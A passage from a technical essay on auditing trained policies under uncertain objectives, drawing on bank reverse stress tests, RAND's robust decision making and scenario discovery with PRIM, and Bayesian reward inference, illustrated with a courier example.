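| 0.40 | 0.12 | too far, raise it |
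| 0.45 | 0.085 | lower it slightly |
| 0.43 | 0.099 | close enough |

Setting $0.4 - 0.7w$ equal to the failure threshold of 0.1 gives the exact answer, $w = 3/7$, or about 0.43. F fails at every weight below that. The auditor has to try both directions, because she would never have found a failure by raising the weight.

The worst-case search returned $w = 0.3$, at the end of the plausible range. The company could reply that hardly anyone cares so little about speed. It would find $w = 0.43$ harder to dismiss, because this is the failing objective closest to the best guess. This objective also depends less on the limits of the range. If the company persuaded the auditor to narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.9, the worst-case search would return 0.4, but the nearest failing objective would still be 0.43.

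The distance from the best guess to the point of failure also shows how much room for error each policy has. F fails after a shift of 0.17. The safe courier, G, has less room, because it fails after a shift of only 0.11, when the weight on speed rises above about 0.71. These distances depend on the best guess. If the best guess were $w = 0.4$, F would already fail.

The loop adjusts the severity of a story but doesn't choose the story. This is a weakness when there is more than one weight, and it affects the banks too. Suppose the auditor adds a third consideration, quietness, on which F scores 0.1 and G scores 0.9, and her best guess gives it no weight. F still fails after she shifts 0.17 of the weight from speed to safety, but it fails after a shift of only 0.11 from speed to quietness. A company that considered only safety would match the target exactly and still overestimate how far F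 is from failure. To find the nearest failure, someone has to try many stories, as the FSA asked firms to do.

### The ECB's 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind, which covered 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. Each bank had to write a geopolitical scenario that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. The CET1 ratio divides a bank's highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity, by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to lose about €3 billion of capital if those assets stayed the same.

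The ECB based the 300-basis-point figure on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median loss among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB considered 300 conservative but not excessively severe. About 20% of the banks chose a higher target. The comparison with past losses is rough, however. *How do you break a bank?* (van Wiggen, 2026) points out that the rules for calculating capital ratios changed a great deal over that period, so the same fall in the ratio need not represent the same loss.

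A loss of this size is serious, but it would not usually make a bank fail. The ECB's test therefore starts from a milder event than the British test, which uses the failure of the business, or New Zealand's, which uses a breach of the bank's legal minimum. The advantage of the ECB's test is that every bank must lose at least the same amount, so a large capital cushion does not by itself explain why one bank needs a harsher scenario than another.

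Banks could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved, but they could assume changes in central banks' interest rates. The ECB reasoned that prudent managers should not count on extraordinary help. The banker at Haldane's seminar had counted on such help.

Each bank also had to explain how events would reach its balance sheet, using three channels:

- **Financial markets:** uncertainty makes investors less willing to take risks.
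- **The real economy:** disruption to trade and commodity markets hurts borrowers.
- **Safety and security:** conflict, physical damage and cyberattacks interrupt business directly.

Most banks based their scenarios mainly on the real economy. The most common trigger events included military conflicts, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tension around Taiwan.

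The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to its own business, so the banks' choices are not forecasts. The FSA, by contrast, had asked for the most likely of the scenarios in which a firm fails. A bank that lends heavily to exporters might therefore write about a trade war for the ECB, even if a property slump were a more likely way for it to lose the same capital.

The banks derived either an ordinary recession or stagflation, in which output stagnates while prices rise, from these triggers. Interest rates rose in some versions and fell in others. Most of the capital loss came from bad loans or lower net interest income, which is what a bank earns on its lending minus what it pays for funding. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading income. The bad loans were concentrated in sectors exposed to trade, energy and supply chains. Military conflict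 particularly damaged agriculture, hotels and restaurants, while cyberattacks hit manufacturing and transport.

The banks also listed operational threats, which did not count towards the 300 basis points. Cyberattacks were on 86 banks' lists, and 57 banks ranked them first. A search that starts from one kind of failure finds the events that cause that kind, so the ECB had to ask about operational threats separately.

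### What went wrong in the banks' models

Reaching the target shows little, because a bank can nearly always do it by making the shocks bigger. Similarly, an auditor without limits can always construct an objective on which a trained policy fails. The useful evidence is how the bank reaches the target, and the ECB found most of the faults there.

At some banks, the sources of the modelled losses did not match the events the bank described, or the simulations had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble. In some models, loan losses or interest income reacted unusually strongly or weakly to the economy, or moved the wrong way, with loan losses sometimes falling as conditions worsened. Some banks also assumed that they would keep expanding their lending through the crisis, which raises modelled income when a downturn should reduce it.

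The weakest point was the link between solvency (having enough capital) and liquidity (having enough cash). Supervisors measure liquidity with the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress and must stay above 100%. Under the banks' own scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year, still far above the minimum. Several banks projected hardly any strain despite the large loss of capital. Some also projected little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity, although other banks' foreign-currency ratios fell below 100%.

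The ECB considers this unrealistic because capital and funding have tended to fail together in past crises. Depositors and lenders may want their money back from a bank that has just lost three points of capital. Under the British definition, that loss of confidence is the failure itself. The ECB's target was a capital figure, so a bank could hit it exactly without modelling the run that might follow. Some of the New Zealand banks did better. Adams-Kane reports that they modelled large increases in their funding costs.

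### Two ways to read an extreme scenario

Some banks in the ECB's exercise needed far larger shocks than others to reach the same minimum loss. The ECB judged the size of each shock against the historical distribution of the variable concerned, such as output, unemployment or house prices. A bank that needs a statistically implausible shock may carry so little risk that only a catastrophe would hurt it. Or its model may underestimate the effect of shocks, in which case the bank would not know that an ordinary recession could cause the same loss.

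The size of the shock doesn't show whether the bank is strong or its model is weak, because either can produce the same number. One way to tell is to give similar banks the same scenario, which Haldane recommended partly because it lets supervisors compare models. If two banks have similar loans and one predicts much smaller losses than the other, at least one of the models needs checking. Outsiders can't make that comparison from the published results, which don't identify the banks. Van Wiggen complains that the sector averages make the weaker banks hard to find, and Good Returns had the same difficulty in New Zealand.

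An audit of the courier can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the auditor measures F's behaviour only on empty streets, where its speed endangers nobody, and F scores 0.75 on safety instead of 0.4. If G still scores 0.8, F's regret is $0.05 - 0.35w$ or zero, whichever is larger. That is at most 0.05, even for someone who cares only about safety, so no weight gives a failing objective. A courier that is safe everywhere would look the same. Before accepting this result, the auditor should check that her measurements would have exposed a courier already known to be dangerous.

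### Letting the bank write its own test

One objection to reverse tests is that the bank designs its own test. The failure is fixed in advance, but the bank still chooses the scenario and, in these exercises, supplies the model. In an ordinary test of its own design, a bank is tempted to pick a mild scenario and report that it survives. In a reverse test, it can instead pick a remote catastrophe and report that nothing less would harm it. A scenario in which the economy shrinks by 24% meets the target, but it gives managers little reason to change anything.

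Supervisors have an answer to part of this. The FSA wanted the most likely of the failing scenarios, so a firm could not choose an exotic catastrophe if something more ordinary would also make it fail. The FSA required the board or senior management to sign off the exercise, and its supervisors could ask a firm to redo poor work. It did not use the results to set capital requirements directly, so firms had less to gain from hiding a weakness. The ECB's findings show that supervisors can detect a bad submission by comparing a bank's narrative with its numbers.

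The claim that a bank knows its own weak points best is weaker, because a bank knows only the ones it has thought of. The engineer who forgot about lava would have forgotten it in a reverse stress test too. Some weaknesses also can't be seen from inside the bank. Haldane observes that a bank needs to know about its trading partners and the firms they deal with, and that foreseeing the full effects of Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008 would have required a map of the entire financial network. He thought the authorities should write scenarios partly because they ought to be less likely to forget disasters, though he admitted that officials had forgotten them too.

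Supervisors can also run the reverse search themselves. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) use a model of the euro area economy and about 90 of its banks, which make up around 70% of the banking sector. They estimate from past data how shocks occur together, simulate a large number of possible futures and pick out those in which the banking system, or a particular bank, falls below a chosen level of capital. They can then select the futures closest to a story policymakers care about.

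This removes the bank's influence over both the story and the model. It also gives each scenario a probability, whereas some earlier researchers used a measure of distance from the average, such as the Mahalanobis distance. But the simulated futures come from one model and historical shocks, so they reveal little about a cyberattack unlike any before it. A bank's own technical staff may know exactly which system's failure would bring the business down. The supervisors' model is therefore best used to check the banks' answers, especially when a bank claims that only an extreme event could hurt it.

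New Zealand has since tried a compromise with eight life and health insurers. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *2026 Banking and Insurance Stress Tests*, the supervisor sets the failure, a breach of the minimum solvency margin, and gives guidance on designing the scenario. The guidance is stricter for health insurers because the supervisor already worries that the cost of claims may rise faster than wages and prices. The courier's auditor could divide the work similarly. She would set the threshold and insist that one search begin from the residents' concerns about safety. The company's staff, who know where the couriers cut corners, would look for the other scenarios.

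## How policy analysts map the conditions under which a plan fails

A reverse stress test produces one or a few failing scenarios, and managers can dismiss each as unlikely. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, prefer to describe the whole range of conditions under which a plan fails. They would report that the fast courier, F, fails whenever the weight on speed is between 0.30 and 0.43, which is 21% of the plausible range. The company, its customers and the residents can then discuss how seriously to take those weights.

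### Agreeing on decisions before assumptions

Governments usually choose a forecast first and then ask which plan does best if the forecast is right. The World Bank (2022) warns that this "predict-then-act" approach can lead to gridlock under deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision cannot settle how likely future events are, which model links actions to results, or how much the results are worth. People who value results differently hold different objectives, so mapping the conditions under which a plan fails suits an audit of a trained policy as well as a plan for a reservoir.

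A forecast also gives a plan's opponents something easy to attack. They can dispute the forecast without discussing the plan, even if they know the plan would also work under their own forecast.

*Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) recommends that analysts start with a proposed plan, find the conditions under which it fails, and only then ask the parties whether those conditions worry them enough to change it. The World Bank's *Embracing uncertainty for better decision-making* points out that people can agree on a plan for very different reasons. A resident who sets the weight on speed at 0.35 and a customer who sets it at 0.8 may never agree on the weight, but both might accept a plan that sends the safe courier, G, down residential streets and F everywhere else.

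### From assumptions to simulations

RAND's first version of this idea did not require a computer. The US Army wanted help planning up to 30 years ahead, and it usually planned by extending current trends into one likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argue that this was reasonable during the Cold War but not afterward, when no single future was very likely. They start from the assumptions in the existing plan, because planners can know what those are.

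These analysts call an assumption important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Once planners have found the important, vulnerable assumptions, they choose signposts, which are events that would warn them that an assumption is failing. They also choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

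In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates this with a plan to have dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. Phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action. If the car has been unreliable, asking to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. For the courier company, the important assumption is that the weight on speed is at least 0.43. A rise in complaints from residents would be a signpost, and keeping G ready would be a hedging action.

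Dewar's evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth.

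People working from a written plan also struggle with combinations. Breaking two assumptions together may be disastrous even if breaking either one alone is safe, and a plan with 30 assumptions has 435 pairs. Simulation models can check them, but RAND's staff disagreed about whether to trust their models. In 1982, while a British task force spent two months sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged colleagues who favoured combat simulations to use them to predict the war. The colleagues declined because they thought the models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

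In 1993, Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. A consolidative model gathers the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. An exploratory model works out the consequences of many assumptions without treating any of them as true. Analysts who run an exploratory model thousands of times can learn which assumptions make a plan fail, even if nobody knows which are right.

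Robust decision making (RDM) combines assumption-based planning with exploratory models. A robust plan is one that does well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. The analysis has five steps:

1. The parties list their goals, the available plans, the uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each plan through many simulated futures.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it misses them.
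4. The parties compare how the plans perform under those conditions.
5. They look for a better plan, often one that changes when a signpost appears, and test it in the same way.

In a typical study, the analyst treats facts about the world, such as rainfall, as uncertain and keeps the goals fixed. To audit F, the analyst instead treats the weights in the objective as uncertain.

### Peeling a box around the failures

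The third step is scenario discovery. The usual tool is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a box, a set of simple limits such as "speed below 0.6", that contains many failures and few other cases. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) describes an early application to California's water supply.

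ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, define the two main measures of a box:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all cases inside the box}}.$$

A box with low coverage misses many failures, and one with low density includes many cases in which the plan works. The third criterion, interpretability, has no agreed measure, but analysts usually count the uncertainties that the box restricts and prefer fewer.

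Suppose the auditor tests the courier on objectives that weigh speed, safety and quietness. She tries six speed weights $w$, from 0.35 to 0.85 in steps of 0.1. For each, she splits the remaining weight between safety and quietness in five ways, with quietness getting a share $k$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. That makes 30 objectives. If F scores 0.1 on quietness and G scores 0.9, the regret of F is $0.4(1-w)(1+k) - 0.3w$, or zero if that is negative. F's regret exceeds the failure threshold of 0.1 on 12 of the 30 objectives: all five with a speed weight of 0.35, four with 0.45, three with 0.55 and none above that.

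PRIM starts with a box around all the cases. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, keeps the cut that leaves the highest density in the box, and repeats. On real data, each slice holds a fixed share of the remaining cases, often 5% or 10%. On this grid, a slice is one value of the speed weight or of the quietness share.

| Slice removed | Cases left | Failures left | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
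| None | 30 | 12 | 100% | 40% |
| Speed 0.85 | 25 | 12 | 100% | 48% |
| Speed 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 100% | 60% |
| Speed 0.65 | 15 | 12 | 100% | 80% |
| Quietness share 0 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 92% |
| Quietness share 0.25 | 9 | 9 | 75% | 100% |

PRIM can also paste slices back on at the end if this doesn't lower the density. The analyst receives the whole sequence of boxes and picks one. With 15 cases left, the rule is "F fails when speed has a weight below 0.6". This box covers every failure but also includes three objectives on which F passes, so it suits an auditor who is afraid of missing a failure. The last box adds the condition that quietness gets at least half of the remaining weight. It leaves out three failures, but F fails on every objective inside it, so it is the better choice for someone who has to convince a sceptical company.

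Classification and regression trees (CART), the main alternative to PRIM, repeatedly split the cases to separate failures from successes as cleanly as possible. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, calls CART greedy and PRIM lenient. CART chooses the split that gives the largest immediate improvement, which can make later splits worse. PRIM removes only a few cases at a time, so a bad cut does less damage.

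### An application to renewable energy

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used PRIM in 2010 to study a proposed requirement for renewable energy in the United States. Their data cover 882 simulated futures that differ in nine uncertain quantities, and they counted 89 of them as failures. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench, the most widely used software for this kind of analysis, repeats their work step by step.

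PRIM's final box contains 45 futures, all of them failures, but it covers only 51% of the failures and restricts six of the nine quantities, which is more conditions than most people could keep in mind. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing an earlier box that restricts four quantities. That box covers 75% of the failures, and 77% of the futures in it are failures.

The analyst then checks whether the restrictions are real or an accident of the sample. When the software repeated the search on ten resampled versions of the data, three restrictions appeared every time and the fourth, on the cost of cellulosic fuel, appeared nine times. But a significance test showed about a 16% chance that the fourth would look this useful by luck, so the tutorial drops it. Dropping it raises coverage slightly, to 76%, and lowers density to 72%.

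The plan therefore fails mainly when the supply of biomass is in roughly the lower 56% of its range, demand for energy responds weakly to price, and the backstop price, at which a substitute for biomass becomes available, is high. The plan fails in 68 of the 95 futures in this box. PRIM found no second box that met the tutorial's standard in the other 787 futures, so the 21 failures among them have no simple description. CART divided the same data into eight boxes, the best of which had 61% coverage and 64% density.

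The results depend on the threshold the analyst sets for failure. PRIM uses only the success-or-failure label, so it gives a narrow failure the same weight as a disaster. An auditor who cares about the difference can run the search again with a threshold that counts only severe failures, then compare the boxes.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) explains RDM with an example from 2000, when Lempert and David Robalino asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise clean technology. Economists often recommend a carbon price, but the case for subsidies depends on how easily new technology spreads without help, which is hard to measure. People's answers also tend to follow their general views about the role of government.

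Robalino and Lempert compared four plans: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax rose at a fixed rate each year, but no faster than the estimated damage from a ton of carbon, and dropped back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended when the subsidized technology had reached a large enough market share or had failed to reach a minimum share in time.

One group of policy analysts simulated businesses that choose between energy technologies with incomplete information and learn partly from each other's experience. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. To keep the simulated futures plausible, the analysts took the range for each input from published estimates and required each run to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. They also ruled out runs in which a technology spread faster than any had before. A search algorithm then looked for futures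 that met these conditions but differed from each other as much as possible. It found 1,611, whose projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two plans. To choose between them, Robalino and Lempert calculated each plan's regret from the total value of world economic output. They had no scenario discovery algorithm yet, so they picked the five inputs most closely correlated with emissions and plotted regret against each pair. Four of these inputs described obstacles to the spread of new technology, and the fifth described the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were both small, and the combination did best otherwise.

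The analysts then drew a map with the probability of serious obstacles on one axis and the probability of high climate damage on the other, and marked which plan was better at each point. Someone who trusts markets and someone who doesn't can each find their own position on it. The combination was better over more of the map, and it lost by much less where it was worse than the tax alone did elsewhere. The boundary between the two areas also lay at economies of scale much smaller than those seen in wind power, solar power and gas turbines, so supporters of the tax alone had to be quite optimistic about how easily technology spreads.

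Because the analysts' conclusion rested on six of the 30 uncertainties, they finally used a search algorithm to look for counterexamples among the others. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence that the result holds within the model, but it cannot show that the model is right. The analysts also did not examine whether a later government would end a subsidy that had failed.

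### Disagreement about the objective

The carbon study's readers disagreed mainly about facts. They could all prefer higher economic output and still differ over how technology spreads, and later evidence might prove one of them right. When a customer and a resident disagree about speed and safety, there may be no fact that would settle the disagreement. A map of failures shows them where they disagree, but not whose objective should count.

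RAND's analysts and their colleagues handle this partly by not combining the goals into one score. In many-objective RDM, a search algorithm finds a set of plans that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, and the parties choose among them after seeing the tradeoffs. Four cities in North Carolina used the approach to coordinate their water plans, although each had its own objectives. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) note that the original version finds candidate plans under a single reference scenario, then tests them in others. It may therefore never test a plan that does badly in the reference scenario but well almost everywhere else.

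The parties also have to agree on which goals to include, and their choice can change the result. RDM analysts commonly prefer the plan that stays within an acceptable level of regret over the widest range of futures. With only speed and safety in the objective, F's regret stays within 0.1 over 79% of the plausible range and G's over 69%, so F looks more robust. When the auditor adds quietness but keeps the same couriers and threshold, F passes on 18 of the 30 sampled objectives and G on 24, so G now looks more robust.

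Analysts call such alternatives rival framings of a problem, and under RDM, the parties should revise the framing when the results surprise them. Several researchers, including Kwakkel, have asked whether this revision leads to the same answer from every starting point. Nobody has worked out when it does, so a group that starts with speed and safety might end with a different courier from a group that starts with noise.

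Lempert and his colleagues defend their approach with an argument from the economist Amartya Sen. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen contrasts theories that first describe a perfectly just society with reasoning that compares the options people actually have. He thinks people with different values will not agree on the ideal and don't need to, because they can often agree that one option is better than another. His argument is convincing when some option is acceptable to everyone, as in the carbon study, where the combined plan did little harm even when it was not the best. It helps less with the courier, since F and G each fail someone. A map of the failures might still prompt the company to train a third courier, which is the purpose of RDM's final step.

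### What a box can miss

A box limits each uncertainty separately, so it fits badly when the failing region is slanted, curved or in several pieces. Ter Horst and colleagues measured this problem on shapes whose true boundaries they knew. They sampled 10,000 points, blurred the edges of each shape to imitate a real simulation, and compared PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), a newer kind of tree that can make slanted cuts.

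| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanted cuts helped surprisingly little. HHCART(D) did slightly better than PRIM on the tilted rectangle, but it split a simple shape into two regions with complicated rules. On the barbell, PRIM missed the bar between the two ends, but HHCART(D) captured it with four conditions, each involving a weighted sum of the uncertainties, which would be hard to explain in a public meeting. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. They tested only two flat shapes and one of the newer algorithms, so another method might do better.

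Other attempts to improve PRIM have also brought modest gains. One version rotates the data before drawing the box, which helps if the whole region slants the same way but makes the rules harder to read. Kwakkel's method optimizes coverage, density and interpretability together, and produces slightly better boxes than an improved PRIM. According to ter Horst and colleagues, few of these variants are widely used. The exception is a new rule for choosing the next cut, which became the default in the most popular software.

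An auditor of objectives has an advantage here, because she can work out the right shape. If the objective is a weighted sum, each rival's lead over the trained policy is linear in the weights. The trained policy fails wherever at least one rival leads by more than the threshold, and each rival's part of that region has a straight boundary. For the courier with three considerations, where $q$ is the weight on quietness, F fails exactly when

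$$0.7w - 0.4q < 0.3.$$

The auditor can report the exact region when there are one or a few rivals, and doesn't need PRIM. A box would be a useful summary if there were thousands of rivals, because the exact description would be too long to read.

Boxes can also change a great deal from one sample to the next. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) explains why. PRIM scores each slice by the share of failures in it, and when a slice contains only a few runs, chance can make PRIM cut the wrong one. Arzamasov and Böhm first train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which futures are failures. The forest then labels a much larger number of new futures, and PRIM draws its box around the predicted failures. In tests on simulations of an electricity grid and on 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed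 by 75% on average. The auditor has to check the forest's accuracy, because any errors in its labels will carry over into the box.

### Shares, probabilities and ranges

F fails on 21% of the range, but that is a 21% chance of failure only if every weight in the range is equally likely. Under deep uncertainty, analysts usually sample evenly because they have no agreed probabilities, so the share mainly reflects how they sampled. If most people near the route are residents who care about safety, the true weight could well be in the failing region.

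RAND's analysts reply that the parties can bring in probabilities after they have seen the region, and may not need exact ones. Suppose all weights inside the failing region are equally likely, as are all weights outside it, but nobody knows which part contains the true weight. F's average regret is 0.145 inside the region and 0.015 outside it, while G's is zero inside and 0.080 outside. F then has the lower expected regret as long as the chance that the true weight is in the failing region is below 31%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 25% can therefore agree to use F.

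The share also depends on the range the auditor chose. If she had sampled weights from 0.3 to 0.6, F would have failed on 43% of them. If she had sampled from 0.4 to 0.9, it would have failed on only 6%. A company that wants a reassuring figure can get one by adding implausible objectives on which its policy does well. The boundary stays at 0.43 whichever range she uses, so it is a better figure to report than the percentage.

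A wide range is safer for finding the boundary, since a range that started at 0.45 would have contained no failures. It takes more runs and may include objectives that nobody holds, but the parties can discard those. They cannot discuss a failure that lies outside the range or depends on something the auditor never listed. Software can search a list of uncertainties thoroughly, as in Robalino and Lempert's search for counterexamples, but people have to write the list. Dewar recommends showing the planners' assumptions to outsiders, with the caveat that these are all the planners could think of, because outsiders often add one that seemed too obvious to write down.

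## Weighing objectives by probability

Bayesian decision theorists think an auditor should always state how likely she considers each objective in the plausible set, and revise those probabilities as evidence arrives. They object to the worst-case search because it treats an unlikely objective the same as a likely one. For example, the fast courier's regret of 0.19 at $w = 0.3$ counts in full even if hardly anyone gives speed so little weight.

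A Bayesian auditor reports how probable failure is and how large the regret is on average:

$$P\big(\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r) > \tau\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r)\big].$$

Her starting distribution is the prior. With a uniform prior over weights from 0.3 to 0.9, F has a 21% chance of failure and an expected regret of 0.043, less than a quarter of its worst-case regret. The safe courier, G, has a 31% chance of failure and an expected regret of 0.063.

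Evidence updates the prior to a posterior. Suppose someone who has watched both couriers picks one, and that people choose F with probability $1/(1+e^{-10(0.7w-0.4)})$, where $0.7w - 0.4$ is F's lead over G. F's chance of failure then falls to 8% if this person picks F and rises to 37% if she picks G. The 10 in the formula is an assumption about how reliably people choose what suits them, and a different number would change both percentages.

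If the weights describe different people instead of uncertainty about one objective, F is certain to fail 21% of those people. The average regret of 0.043 does not show that most of the regret falls on those who care most about safety.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started the line of work that treats a proxy reward as evidence about the true objective. In inverse reward design, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it, the designer has a true objective $r^*$ in mind and writes a proxy $\tilde r$ that she expects to produce good behaviour in the training environment. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy the better it works there:

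$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\tilde r}, r^*)\big)}{Z(r^*)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that results from training on the proxy, and $V_{\text{train}}$ is its value in the training environment, scored on the true objective. The number $\beta$ describes the designer's skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she almost always writes one that works. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

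$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\tilde r}, r^*)\big)}{Z(r^*)}\, P(r^*), \qquad Z(r^*) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{r'}, r^*)\big)\, dr'.$$

The normalising term $Z$ adds up how well every proxy $r'$ that the designer could have written would have done. Without it, an objective that gives ten extra points to all behaviour would seem to explain any proxy very well. But $Z$ is very hard to compute, because each proxy in the integral requires solving a planning problem, there may be infinitely many proxies, and the calculation has to be repeated for every candidate objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a finite sample of proxies. The other borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from demonstrations of behaviour. This second approximation treats the written reward as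 if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the reward produces in training.

Alice, the engineer, forgot the lava penalty. The formula gives the same likelihood to the objective with the penalty and the one without it, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often robots entered lava while trying to reach a target on a grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate signal for each terrain. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The hardest versions gave the robot only 50 raw measurements per cell and no signal for lava. Robots that took the proxy literally often drove into lava, while robots that used the posterior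 mostly avoided it, even without a lava signal. Both kinds did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled objectives from the posterior and planned for the worst one at each step. Planning for the highest expected reward would have ignored the uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning for the average objective. Likewise, the gap of 0.02 between the couriers' expected regrets equals the gap between their values at the average weight of 0.6. Regan and Boutilier thought an adversary that could change the objective at each step was too powerful, but here it worked better than a single worst objective for the whole route, probably because no single sample then had to penalise every dangerous kind of cell. The experiment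 therefore supports using probabilities to decide which objectives to consider, but not averaging over them. A drawback of planning for the worst objective is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

### Percentiles and confidence bounds

Percentile criteria lie between the average and the worst case. An auditor who uses the 95th percentile ignores the 5% of objectives on which the policy does worst and reports the largest regret on the rest. For F under the uniform prior, that regret is 0.169. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies such criteria for choosing a policy and finds that some forms can be solved efficiently while others are highly intractable. Regan and Boutilier complain that the approach is neither fully Bayesian nor able to bound performance. The first complaint seems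 minor, but the second is fair, because F's regret can be as high as 0.19 if the true weight is in the excluded 5%.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the percentile to audit a fixed policy. The method samples objectives from the posterior given demonstrations, calculates the policy's regret on each, and sorts the results. To allow for sampling error, it uses a value slightly above the sample percentile. With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest regret, not the 950th.

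On 200 random grid worlds, a single demonstration gave a bound that exceeded the true regret by 0.94 on average and held in 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee as much. Brown and Niekum then used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies in a driving simulator:

| Driving policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on regret | Bound on 95th percentile |
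|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random and the safe driver kept to the right, so the worst objective for the safe driver is one that depends only on lanes. This is the best example for the Bayesian approach, but the comparison is a little unfair because the worst-case calculation admitted every objective of a given total size, including ones that make the demonstrator's efforts to avoid collisions pointless. A careful worst-case auditor would have excluded those from the plausible set, but doing so requires judging how well each objective explains the demonstration, which is most of what a Bayesian does.

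The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. When demonstrators acted randomly 20% of the time and the program assumed they were nearly perfect, the bounds often fell below the true regret.

Three years later, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made the method fast enough for Atari games. They inferred the objective from rankings of recorded games, which avoids solving a planning problem for each candidate. A laptop could draw 100,000 objectives in about five minutes, whereas the older method needed more than ten hours for one. They then scored several policies, including one that never acts:

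| Game and policy | Predicted score, mean | Predicted score, 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, never acts | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable objective | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, never acts | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy has the best mean because many of the sampled objectives give a little reward for every moment of play and the policy survives until the emulator stops. Its low 5th percentile reveals that it is a bad policy. In Breakout, the 5th percentile wrongly makes the best player look bad, because that player hit bricks that nobody had reached in the recorded games. Brown and colleagues then added one game by each of the two suspicious policies to the rankings. The best player's 5th percentile rose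 to 289.1, and the idle policy's mean fell to −5.0. A bad percentile can therefore mean either that the policy is bad or that there is too little evidence about it, and asking someone to rank one more game may show which.

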